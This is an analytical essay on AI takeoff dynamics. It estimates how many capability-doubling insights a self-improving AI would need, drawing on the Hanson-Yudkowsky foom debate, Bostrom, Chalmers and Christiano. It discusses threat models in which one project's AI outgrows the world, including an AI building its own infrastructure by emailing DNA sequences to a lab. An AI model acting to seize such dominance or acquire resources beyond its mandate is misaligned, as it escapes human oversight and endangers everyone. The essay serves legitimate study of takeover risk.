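# How many capability-doubling insights would an AI takeoff need?

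## The idea of a chain of insights that leads to a takeoff

A takeoff is a rapid rise of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One proposed route is a chain of insights. An AI system finds a deep idea about how minds should work, rebuilds itself around it, and becomes perhaps twice as effective. It then uses the extra ability to find the next idea. After ten doublings, the system would be about a thousand times as effective as when it began.

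The idea goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its fullest discussion was a debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts it, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects something close to it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Much of their disagreement is about what makes a mind powerful.

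### Architecture, content and hardware

An architectural insight is an idea about how to build a thinking or learning system, and it improves the system across many tasks. Content is the system's particular facts, skills, routines and special-purpose parts.

Yudkowsky defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that reduces the work of solving a whole range of problems. For example, a child can memorise sums one at a time, such as 7 + 5 = 12 and 8 + 6 = 14, or learn to add in columns and carry, which works for any two numbers. The memorised sums are content, and the column method corresponds to the insight. Yudkowsky made the same point in a 2008 parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. They never reach general addition, because the special cases already cover nearly everything they meet.

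In machine learning, his standard example is the Bayesian network, a method of reasoning about uncertain causes that he associates with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a program has to reason about thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient. A table with a probability for every combination of answers would have over a billion entries. A Bayesian network instead has arrows from causes to effects, and for each fact it stores only how that fact depends on its direct causes. If no fact has more than three direct causes, 240 numbers are enough. The method counts as architecture because it also works for a failing engine or a suspicious bank transfer, while the 240 medical probabilities are content.

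More hardware is also different from an insight, because a faster chip runs the same method sooner without changing it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) also leaves out the advantages of silicon over brain tissue, and of code that can modify itself, because every competing AI team would have them.

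The line between architecture and content is less clear than the definitions suggest. In their live debate, Hanson agreed that a human-sized head could hold far more useful machinery than it does now. He said he would call most of that machinery content, while Yudkowsky might call it architecture, and that a million little pieces of architecture amount to content anyway. So they disagree partly about how many pieces make up a mind's power. A system could become a thousand times better through ten deep ideas or ten thousand small ones, but only the ten deep ideas would form the kind of chain described above.

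### From Good's argument to the live debate

Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual work would design better machines than humans can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) spells out the chain this implies, in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Good did not claim that the later machines would advance by a few deep insights, and he declined to guess what principles they would devise.

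The argument first used doublings of hardware speed. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs doing the work that keeps computer speeds doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster machines finish the next in one year and the one after that in six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers quotes a compact version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later marked as obsolete. Ord lists what the model leaves out, including the growing amounts of labour and capital that each generation of chips has required. The larger gap for this report is that Solomonoff's model doubles only speed. His machines have the same ideas faster, and the model doesn't require any of them to have a better idea about how to think.

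In June 2008, Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, the blog he then shared with Hanson, that the great optimisers in Earth's history have almost never improved their own design. Evolution produced cats and butterflies while its procedure of mutation and selection barely changed, and humans produced science without rewriting the brain. He thought an AI that understood its own source code would have no such fixed part. Hanson replied that being able to change one's own design does not mean knowing how to change it usefully.

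The main debate followed that November and December. Hanson opened with UberTool, an imaginary company that finds a set of tools good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team displaced nobody. Hanson asked why a small self-improving AI should do better. Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting, because he thought an AI that rewrites itself changes the thing that does the inventing, whereas a better mouse doesn't change the user's brain.

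They debated in person on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of their world than the first movers in farming or industry did. Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team adds a few deep insights of its own to the published ones and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The audience favoured the motion by 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided.

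The main disagreement was over whether a takeoff would be local, meaning that one project would outgrow the rest of the world combined. Hanson doubted this, though he agreed that machines might make the whole world economy grow much faster. The distinction matters for the chain of insights because a series of large discoveries that everyone shares could produce a takeoff without a single winner.

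### Hanson's statement of the scenario

Four days after the live debate, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson described what would have to happen for the basement project to win. He thinks this scenario quite unlikely, but his account of the chain is the clearest that either man gave. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Many powerful insights into the architecture of thinking in general remain undiscovered. A brain would need restructuring to use them, so ordinary humans cannot.
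2. AI research reaches a pivotal level of development.
3. One team discovers a powerful insight and builds an AI around it.
4. That AI searches for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams that share their results, taken together.
5. It finds another insight, restructures itself to use it, and repeats the process until it is extraordinarily good at thinking in general.
6. It then learns faster than everyone else combined. It starts out knowing almost nothing, and within a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world.

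Hanson allows that the first insight, if powerful enough, might be sufficient for the whole takeoff, without a chain of further insights.

Step 4 compares the team with all its rivals combined, which is much more demanding than a comparison with the next-best team. Suppose that research output adds up across teams. A team that does a third of the world's AI research would match everyone else combined after one insight that doubled its output. A team that does one percent would need to become about a hundred times as productive. The smaller team would therefore need a much larger first insight, or several in a row before its rivals found or copied them.

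Step 6 concerns content, because even in this scenario the AI needs more than better architecture to take over the world. Better architecture makes it learn faster, but it still has to acquire the same sort of detailed knowledge that the rest of the world already has. Yudkowsky expected it to get much of that knowledge directly from the internet. Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mostly from its stock of knowledge, and that useful innovations are mostly small and leak to competitors.

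### Two different counts of insights

The question "how many insights are left?" can mean how many insights people still need to build a human-level AI, or how many more that AI would need to leave everyone else behind. During the live debate, Yudkowsky estimated about ten for building the AI and "one or two" for pulling ahead. These estimates don't conflict, because they answer different questions.

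The number of insights needed to build human-level AI doesn't determine how many a takeoff would need afterwards, or vice versa. If building human-level AI takes fifty more insights, it may arrive decades later but could still improve abruptly once it does. If it takes only two, human-level AI may come soon and then improve slowly because there are no more large ideas to find. Human researchers, rather than AI, make the discoveries that lead to human-level AI, and they publish many of them. Yudkowsky suggested that a winning project might have five insights of its own while industry published another ten. A project loses its lead if others soon acquire the insights that put it ahead.

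There may be no clear day when one count stops and the other starts. Chalmers points out that the chain could begin with a system below human level, if that system could improve itself or design better successors. Ord notes that AI already helps write the code for new AI systems and run the experiments that improve them, and he uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work. The point at which AI does most of the searching for new insights is probably a more useful dividing line than human-level ability.

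### What the chain takes for granted

The chain rests on three assumptions: each insight is large, the next one is always within reach, and the gains multiply.

Size matters because gains can shrink from one step to the next. Chalmers calls the central premise of Good's argument the proportionality thesis. This is the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis might fail, he says, if a 10% increase in intelligence yielded only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplied together, those gains would leave the system only about 21% above where it started, even if the series continued forever. But Chalmers's argument requires only enough steps to reach superintelligence, each a fixed multiple of the last.

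Whether an AI reaches the next insight depends on how much work it takes to find, as well as on whether it exists. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code over and over, so a self-improving AI must invent something new each time. Suppose each insight doubles the AI's research ability. If the next insight takes the same amount of work as the last, the AI finds it in half the time, as in Solomonoff's series. If each insight takes twice the work of the last, they arrive at a steady pace. If each takes three times the work, each wait is 1.5 times as long as the one before, so progress slows even though every insight still doubles the AI's ability.

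The number of insights needed also depends on how their gains combine. Ten doublings that multiply give a factor of 1,024, while ten gains that each add the system's starting ability give a factor of 11. Real improvements might well fall in between, because two ideas can remove the same waste. If one technique halves the cost of training by discarding useless data and another halves it by learning less from useless data, using both will cut the cost by less than a factor of four.

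The doubling is an idealisation to simplify the arithmetic. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky claimed that each insight would double an AI's effectiveness. In December 2008, Hanson measured the whole climb in doublings and estimated about sixty. In the live debate, he gave a group that "jumps a factor of two" on its own as an example of local progress, and said that being twice as good at one thing is not often a big advantage.

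The number of doublings also depends on what is being measured, and intelligence has no agreed scale. Ord illustrates the problem with chess, where researchers usually report a program's strength as an Elo rating. Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds double about every 120 points. A program that climbs from 2,000 to 3,200 has therefore raised its rating by 60% but doubled its odds about ten times.

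## How many doublings different takeoffs would need

Once someone has chosen a measure of effectiveness, counting the doublings takes one line of arithmetic. If each insight multiplies effectiveness by a factor g, then n insights multiply it by gⁿ. To become R times as effective as it was at the start, a system therefore needs

n = log R / log g

insights. The logarithms can have any base, provided both have the same one. For doublings, g is 2, and a thousandfold gain takes 6.91 / 0.693, or about ten. The table applies the formula to five targets, with the answers rounded to the nearest whole step.

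| Target | Ratio R | Steps of 1.1 | Steps of 1.5 | Doublings | Tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability | 100 | 48 | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| A thousandfold gain | 1,000 | 72 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| From a $1 billion budget to world output | 128,000 | 123 | 29 | 17 | 5 |
| A millionfold speed-up | 1,000,000 | 145 | 34 | 20 | 6 |
| From one person to eight billion | 8,000,000,000 | 239 | 56 | 33 | 10 |

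The smallest target comes from a question at the 2011 live debate. An audience member asked about the time a machine would take to go from a tenth as effective as humans to ten times as effective at tasks such as making better AI. This hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a shorter time would make a local takeoff more likely, if all other speeds stayed the same.

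The count depends only weakly on the target. Overestimating R by a factor of ten adds 3.3 doublings, and raising the target from a millionfold to a billionfold gain adds ten. Even the sixty doublings that Hanson estimated in 2008, a factor of about a billion billion, are only three times as many as a millionfold gain needs. The size of each step matters much more. If a typical insight improves capability by 10% instead of doubling it, every count in the doublings column rises by a factor of about seven, which adds more than a hundred insights to the count for a millionfold gain.

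### A millionfold speed-up

In the live debate, Yudkowsky held up a laptop that ran at about two billion cycles a second and compared it with the brain, which he put at about two hundred cycles a second. Those figures differ by a factor of ten million, but he used one million in his example. A machine that did the brain's work a million times faster would get through a subjective year in 31 seconds. At that speed, the time since Socrates would pass in about 21 hours, not the roughly eight hours he gave.

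A factor of a million is about twenty doublings, but one insight might produce all of them if it lets a system use an advantage that the hardware already has. Yudkowsky, for example, imagined somebody working out how to run the brain's kind of algorithm on a chip, where it would immediately run at the chip's speed.

The starting point could also be off by twenty doublings. Another questioner asked what would happen if the first artificial human brain ran at a billionth of human speed. Yudkowsky replied that the first brain scanned into a computer might run at a thousandth of human speed or a thousand times human speed, depending on the price of computing when scanning and modelling became good enough. Those speeds differ by a factor of a million, and the difference doesn't depend on anyone's insight into how minds work.

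A count of thinking speed leaves out, above all, the rest of the world, which doesn't speed up. A third questioner pointed out that a very fast machine would still have to deal with stock exchanges, mines and factories at their own pace. Yudkowsky answered that it could build its own infrastructure, perhaps by emailing a DNA sequence to a laboratory that returns the proteins within 72 hours. At a million-to-one speedup, that wait would last about 8,200 subjective years, and he thought there might be faster ways. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly objects that faster thought would not speed up progress all that much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. His objection appears in *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the fourth chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

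Kelly's point is serious even if research involves only a little waiting. Suppose that thinking takes up 99% of the time needed to find the next improvement, and waiting for experiments takes up the other 1%. Even infinitely fast thought would then make the work only a hundred times faster, so a machine whose thinking speed had doubled twenty times would achieve fewer than seven doublings of research speed.

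### From one person to eight billion

Bostrom defines a "human baseline", the intellectual ability of one ordinary adult, and a "civilization baseline", the combined ability of humanity. A crude way to estimate the distance between them, which isn't Bostrom's, is to count people. Going from one person to eight billion takes about 33 doublings.

Counting from one person may set the AI's starting point too low. In the live debate, Hanson said he was being asked to believe in something small "on even a town scale" that grows bigger than the world. A project that starts with the ability of a town of ten thousand people needs about twenty doublings to match eight billion people.

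A head count also assumes that people's abilities add up, which Yudkowsky denied. He said that six billion humans are not six billion times as smart as one, and that paying for twice as many researchers brings twice as many papers but not twice as much progress. If a group's intellectual output grew only with the square root of its size, eight billion people would produce about 89,000 times as much as one person, and the AI would need 16 or 17 doublings instead of 33. The square root is only an illustration, but any diminishing returns to group size would reduce the number of doublings needed.

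On some tasks, though, no number of weaker minds can match a stronger one. Yudkowsky's example was that a human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees can't compete with one human. If an AI improved in this way, it could surpass humanity at some tasks after very few doublings, however they were measured, and we would learn little from comparing it to a number of people.

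Some of the 33 doublings might need no insight. Once a program can do the work of one person, a project can run more copies of it by buying more chips. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom argues that a project might grow by orders of magnitude this way. A comment below the guide raises the good objection that if extra hardware is cheap and useful, the project has probably already bought a lot of it on the way to human level. Even a hundredfold expansion would supply fewer than seven doublings, and the project could make that jump only once.

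Bostrom also defines a crossover, the point after which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than the work of others does. The position of the crossover determines how many of the doublings the AI has to find for itself. If an AI starts out as the equal of one person on a team of a thousand, and contributions add up, it matches its human colleagues combined after ten doublings and humanity as a whole after about 23 more. People would do most of the work on the first ten, so the self-improving chain would properly cover only the remaining 23.

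The crossover comes later if the project relies on the whole world's research. *Superintelligence 6* includes a simple model of two projects that start at a tenth of the world's size and with the same growth rate. The one that supplies all its own inputs is past the crossover from the beginning. The one that draws on the world's work reaches it only after 3.3 doublings, when it is as large as the world, and its growth is less abrupt. It therefore has no long period of improving itself while still small.

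### From one project's budget to world output

A third way to measure the distance is to compare a project's annual spending with world output. World output will pass $128 trillion by the end of 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on International Monetary Fund forecasts. A hypothetical project that spends $1 billion a year is 17 doublings below that. A $10 million team in a basement is about 24 doublings below it, and a $100 billion project is about ten.

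Doublings of this sort are easy to underrate because most of the absolute growth comes at the end. Voronoi puts the US economy at $32.64 trillion. A $1 billion project would need 15 doublings to reach that size, and then only two more to match world output.

The comparison sets a project's budget, which is an input, against world output, which is the value of what the economy produces. A project that doubles its effectiveness can produce twice as much with the same budget, but it may not earn twice as much, because the price of a good usually falls when its supply doubles. It might also get much better at research without getting any better at growing wheat.

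Much of world output also has little to do with AI research. Hanson said in the live debate that about 70% of the world's income goes to pay for creatures with brains. Counting only that part would lower the target to about $90 trillion, which removes just half a doubling. Comparing the project with other AI researchers makes a bigger difference. In a field that spends $100 billion a year, a $1 billion project would match everyone else combined after fewer than seven doublings, but it would still be more than ten doublings short of world output. A project might therefore dominate AI research without coming close to dominating the world economy.

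Finally, the target grows over time, since world output has risen by roughly $20 trillion since 2023, according to Voronoi's figures, which are in current dollars and so include inflation. That is about a quarter of a doubling in three years. This growth hardly affects a chain of doublings that finishes within weeks, but it would matter if each doubling took a decade.

### Twice as effective at what?

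The three targets use different measures: thinking speed, numbers of people and money. A system can double on one and barely change on another.

*Superintelligence 5*, an earlier instalment of the same reading guide, summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, and the meaning of a doubling is unclear for one of them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, and a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It is clear what it means to double a speed or a number of minds. But a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, and it isn't obvious what doubling that ability would mean.

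A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks whether one computer is twice as smart as another because it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by some fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. If each doubling of computing power added half a day to the useful range of a forecast, ten doublings would make the computer about a thousand times as powerful and extend the forecast by five days. The same progress would sound like a takeoff if measured by computing power, but not if measured by forecast range.

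Machine learning has the same problem. Researchers often combine hardware and methods into effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. An insight that halves the cost of training a given model doubles the effective compute that a fixed budget can buy, but it doesn't necessarily make the trained model faster or much more accurate.

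A model's reducible error (the part of its prediction error that more training can remove) often falls roughly as a power of effective compute. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, each doubling of effective compute multiplies the reducible error by 2 to the power −0.05, or about 0.966, a cut of only about 3%. Ten doublings cut it by 29%, and halving it takes twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase.

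If "twice as effective" means reaching the same performance with half the training compute, a thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings of effective compute. If it means making half as many prediction errors, the same improvement takes about two hundred, because each halving of error requires about twenty doublings. Smaller gains still matter, since a small fall in prediction error can come with a large change in what a model can do.

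Research output is the most important measure for the chain, because research produces the next insight. Improving a product can add very little to research output. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of a Google search engine that becomes 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and their next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Google would need about 1,400 such improvements to double the speed of its own work. If instead its products did nearly everything for its employees, from driving their cars to organising their thoughts, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the employees nearly 10% more productive. Seven or eight improvements would then double Google's speed, and it would have reached the crossover.

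An early AI might also be very uneven in its abilities. Yudkowsky hoped to build one so unlike a human that it would make no sense to ask how fast it ran relative to a person. He expected it to do arithmetic immensely faster than people from the start, which would put it dozens of doublings ahead of us on that task. He thought it might at first do basic scientific research a bit more slowly than people.

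### How dense the insights would have to be

The basement scenario assumes that many powerful insights remain to be found, and we can roughly estimate how reliably each would have to lead to the next. Let p be the chance, after each doubling, that the system can find and use another capability-doubling insight before the project stalls. If these chances are independent, the chance of n doublings in a row is pⁿ.

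| Chance that each next doubling is within reach | Run of 10 | Run of 20 | Run of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 8.6 billion |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 72% |

To have an even chance of completing ten doublings in a row, a system needs p to be about 93% at each step. For 33 doublings, it needs about 98%. If the next idea is usually but not nearly always available, progress would come in short bursts. The average run is nine doublings at p = 90% and one at p = 50%.

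A takeoff would need fewer insights if each were larger. Three tenfold insights give the same thousandfold gain as ten doublings. If each tenfold insight has a 70% chance, all three are about as likely to happen as ten doublings with a 90% chance each. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI needs only one or two more insights to pull ahead, it has a 25% to 50% chance of doing so even if each insight has only a 50% chance.

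The assumption that the steps are independent is doubtful, however, and it can make a long run look much less likely than it is. Suppose good ideas about minds are equally likely to be plentiful, with p at 99%, or scarce, with p at 50%. The average p is about 75%, and ten independent steps at 75% would all succeed only about 5% of the time. But the real chance of ten successes in a row is about 45%, because the run would succeed about 90% of the time if ideas are plentiful. Most of the uncertainty is then about whether ideas are plentiful, rather than about luck at each step. Someone who gets a tiny probability by multiplying ten middling guesses has probably made the mistake of treating the steps as independent.

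It's also easy to set p too low by considering only one idea when any of several could supply the next doubling. If three insights could each supply it, and each has an independent 50% chance of being within reach, the chance that at least one is within reach is 87.5%. If this holds for every doubling, the chance of ten in a row rises from 0.1% to 26%.

A missing insight might only delay the chain, since human researchers or another company's AI could find it later. The takeoff would then continue, but the project could easily lose its lead.

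### Doublings that rivals lack

For a local takeoff, a doubling counts only if other projects don't have it too. If a project has made *a* doublings that its rivals lack, and they have made *b* doublings that it lacks, its position relative to theirs improves by a factor of 2^(*a* − *b*).

In one of Hanson's examples, one team has thirty insights that the others lack, and the others have thirty that it lacks. If every insight were a doubling, each side would become about a billion times as effective, and neither would be ahead. In another of his examples, the world finds and shares a one percent improvement every day. Those gains would multiply to a factor of about 38 in a year, or just over five doublings, without giving anyone a lead. A group that made a single doubling alone would gain more on its rivals than it would from all those shared improvements.

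The millionfold speed-up, which equals twenty doublings, may also give no team an advantage, since its rivals would have fast chips too. Hanson applied the same reasoning to scanned human brains running at twenty times human speed, a gain of more than four doublings. The whole economy would grow faster, but no team would gain on the others unless it could run its scanned brains more cheaply.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a project with five private insights and ten published ones. If each insight doubled the effectiveness of anyone who had it, the published ones would help everyone equally, and the private ones would make the project 32 times as effective relative to its rivals. A project that began with 1% of the world's AI research would then be doing about 24% of it, and would need two more private doublings to do more than everyone else combined.

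Copying limits the project's lead. If rivals have always copied one of its doublings by the time it has found three more, its capability relative to theirs never grows more than about eightfold, whether it makes ten doublings or a hundred. A project that starts with 1% of the field would stay below 8%. A local takeoff therefore depends more on how many doublings fit into the time rivals need to catch up than on the total number of insights in existence.

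It is hard to say how large a lead must be to give control of a market. Yudkowsky cited an analysis by Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2008 debate, suggesting that whoever could run scanned brains just 10% faster would soon sell to everyone. But Yudkowsky also mentioned a study, which he thought was by the consultancy McKinsey, in which factory productivity varied by a factor of five, or more than two doublings. The less efficient factories still took ten years to go out of business.

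## The case that a few deep insights are enough

If rivals copy a project's advances quickly, the project can outgrow the world only if it needs very few steps to gain a commanding lead. Yudkowsky thinks it would need very few, and in 2011 he guessed that "one or two" insights would be enough once somebody could build a human-level AI. In his view, an insight can add little capability until the others are in place, and then far more than double it.

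### Where the guesses came from

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person, Yudkowsky explained how he had arrived at "about ten" insights for building the AI. He took Judea Pearl's work on causes and probabilities as one unit. Then he compared what an encyclopedia of cognitive science could already explain with what it couldn't, and asked how many more ideas the size of Pearl's would fill the gap. He was sure the answer was more than one and fewer than a thousand, and he doubted it was as high as a hundred. He admitted that his estimate was mostly intuition from wide reading.

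He also argued from the size of the human genome. It holds about 750 megabytes, he said, at least 90% of it is almost certainly junk, and the rest has to describe the whole body as well as the brain. This is a good argument against millions of separate design principles but a weak one against thousands. If each principle took 30 kilobytes to describe, about ten pages of text, the remaining 75 megabytes could hold 2,500 of them.

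Hanson said that the basement scenario needed a whole series of powerful architectural insights. Yudkowsky replied that it needed just one or two, and that something similar had happened before. Natural selection had been building up useful designs for many millions of years when a new kind of brain appeared that could produce in hours what had taken selection millions of years.

So "one or two" never meant one or two steps of equal size. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that insights often lead to other insights, but that repeating one doesn't bring the same gain again. Nobody can repeat Newton's work and get a calculus that is twice as powerful, then three times. His nearest example from biology is the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It could make many more kinds of protein than the cell was using when the ribosome evolved, so it made many later inventions easier. The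 value of an insight like that depends on how many problems it turns out to help solve, which nobody knows in advance.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change can matter so much is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two lineages separated about five million years ago and, by his figure, share 95% of their DNA. Their brains have almost the same areas, though some are larger in humans.

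Complex new machinery takes longer than that to evolve, because in a species that reproduces sexually it has to arrive piece by piece. If a mechanism needs ten genes and half the population has each one, only about one individual in a thousand will have all ten. Selection therefore can't favour the mechanism until most of its parts are common. Whatever sets humans apart from chimpanzees must therefore be a fairly small addition to a design that both species share.

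Humans and chimpanzees differ enormously in what they can achieve. Chimpanzees have skills that we lack, such as drawing ants out of a nest with a stick, but their experience gives them no advantage in any science. Yudkowsky concluded that a little extra architecture had mattered more than a very large stock of content.

A rough calculation supports him. He mentioned one limit on the speed of evolution, about one bit of information per generation. Five million years is about 200,000 generations, so evolution would have added about 25 kilobytes on the human side, for body and brain together. That is less than one of the ten-page descriptions above. He noted that evolution could be faster according to another argument, and a 25-kilobyte change can do a lot to a program of many megabytes. Still, it would be hard to fit hundreds of deep ideas into 25 kilobytes.

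It is less clear that the addition was a single insight. In 2008 Yudkowsky called it "a whole bag of design improvements", each of which made the next more likely. He guessed that modelling other minds helped our ancestors to model their own, which led to language, then politics, then selection for wit. If he was right, the human advantage came from a quick run of modest steps, and the comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence that the distance between the two species was short than that crossing it took few insights.

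### Whether the gain came from culture

Hanson agreed that humans had outcompeted every other species, but he credited culture. Language let people pass on what they learned, so knowledge could build up in a society as well as in genes. He thought chimpanzees lag mainly because they lack the social instincts to work with others, and that tame ones could do many jobs.

But a species can acquire culture only once. Hanson imagined giving a group of humans a further improvement in brain design and leaving them in a forest. The rest of us would still outcompete them, because we would have everything our society has built up. Someone who expects a takeoff therefore has to believe in further changes about as important as the arrival of culture.

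Yudkowsky answered with the example of Kanzi, a bonobo (he called him a chimpanzee) who grew up among people. When researchers tried to teach human skills to Kanzi's mother, the young Kanzi picked some up by watching, but he didn't become a scientist. Culture evidently needs a brain that can use it, though we can't tell from one ape's upbringing how much of the human advantage comes from culture and how much from the brain.

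In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepted that the more of the moon landing we credit to large populations and writing, the less we can credit to better brains, and that passing on knowledge might be a threshold that a species crosses only once. But he doubted that humans are all the way across it, and suggested they could be only 1% of the way. We pass on skills slowly, through speech and text, while AIs might copy a whole skill from one mind to another, or thousands of Einstein-level AIs might share their thoughts.

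He then raised a good objection to his own answer: the first 1% might be worth more than the rest. A thousand minds that share a little of what they learn might outcompete a hundred million that share nothing, but that doesn't mean a thousand minds with perfect sharing would outcompete a hundred million that share as humans do. He countered that the printing press seemed to bring larger returns than speech or writing had, even though people had crossed the threshold long before.

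Yudkowsky treated generality in the same way. He doubted that our ancestors had crossed a line beyond which a mind can think about anything. Some humans can learn linear algebra and no chimpanzee can, which may suggest such a line, but many people try to learn it and fail. A mind that could rewrite its own code to suit each new problem would also be more general than any of us. He was willing to believe in one-time thresholds, but not that a species as young as ours had already passed all the important ones.

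That seems right. It allows for another gain as large as the human one, but it gives no estimate of how many such gains remain or how hard they are to find.

### What the fossil record adds

In the same paper, Yudkowsky argued that brains did not become steadily harder to improve as they got better. Part of his evidence is that brains use a lot of energy, about 20% of the body's total in humans. Suppose a mutation allowed the human brain to do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were no longer worth much, the brain would shrink and the body would save the energy. But our ancestors' brains grew, and ours are now about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

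The dates support the same conclusion. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, came about 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, which came about 1.8 million years before modern humans. If each advance had taken ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

Selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time and hidden the growing difficulty of improving the brain, but Yudkowsky thought it could hide only so much. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of size *N*, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. One with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes about 8,750. If improvements to the brain had become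 much less useful, most of them would have disappeared.

However, the formula describes reproductive fitness, while the argument depends on a fact about thinking. Yudkowsky conceded that if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny mental advantage can bring a large reward in offspring. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no such reward. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study it.

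The evidence, even if it holds up, is about a long series of small mutations. It makes it less likely that further improvement was becoming much harder just as evolution reached the human level, but it doesn't show whether an AI would improve in a few large steps.

### When the last insight is worth more than the rest

The clearest argument for large insights came in an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had written that before an incredibly intelligent AI there will probably be a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but less than 10% of our impact. In 2011 he had made the same point by comparison with dialling a telephone number,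 where getting 90% of the digits right still fails to reach the person.

To see how this affects a count of doublings, suppose AI research consists of twenty kinds of work that people do one after another, each taking the same amount of time. Each insight lets a machine do one kind of work a million times as fast, while people continue to do the rest.

| Insights found | Research speed (people alone = 1) | Doublings so far |
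|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 19 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

The first nineteen insights together bring just over four doublings, and the twentieth brings more than fifteen. Assuming one doubling per insight would give the right total but be badly wrong about how much each insight contributes. A project with all twenty would do research 50,000 times as fast as a rival with nineteen.

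The last insight in this example is no deeper than the others. Any of the twenty would have had the same effect if it had come last, because it would have removed the last piece of work that has to wait for a person. An insight's value therefore depends on which others are already in place.

The jump would be this large only if the machine gained the last ability all at once. If it first took over half of the twentieth kind of work, research would go 40 times as fast as with people alone. At 90% it would go 200 times as fast, and at 99% about 2,000 times. Research would still speed up sharply, but in stages, and rivals might have time to react.

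Christiano expected something closer to this gradual version. He argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless to us because evolution didn't select them for usefulness. AI developers do want useful systems, so they will build crude versions of any valuable ability as early as they can, even if those versions are slow or expensive. Yudkowsky answered that what evolution selected for doesn't change what it produced. A brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be able to build a nuclear plant, so small additions with very wide effects do exist. I think Yudkowsky establishes that sharp thresholds are possible, but Christiano gives a good reason to expect fewer of them when people are deliberately looking for the missing ability.

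Hanson accepted a sharp threshold in one case, the computer model of a scanned human brain. A slightly wrong model is useless, but a correct one works as well as the person did. If computing were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once, but he thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive.

The evidence from machine learning is mixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats threshold effects as the most compelling argument for sudden jumps in future AI. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, begins to help only when models are large enough. But very large jumps in performance appear to be rare, especially when researchers test models at closely spaced amounts of computation, and general abilities tend not to jump.

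### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It used one neural network where its predecessor had used two, and after three days of self-play it was better than any human. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the debate. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and the program got better when its designers discarded all of it. In about two years, computer Go went from never having come close to beating a professional to far surpassing the best players, without any self-improving AI.

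The Go result is a real problem for the view that a powerful system must inherit a large stock of human knowledge. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules are fixed and a program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for outside events. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that humans had the same rules and still needed centuries. That is a fair answer about Go, but it is much weaker for medicine or engineering, where a system can't generate all its own evidence.

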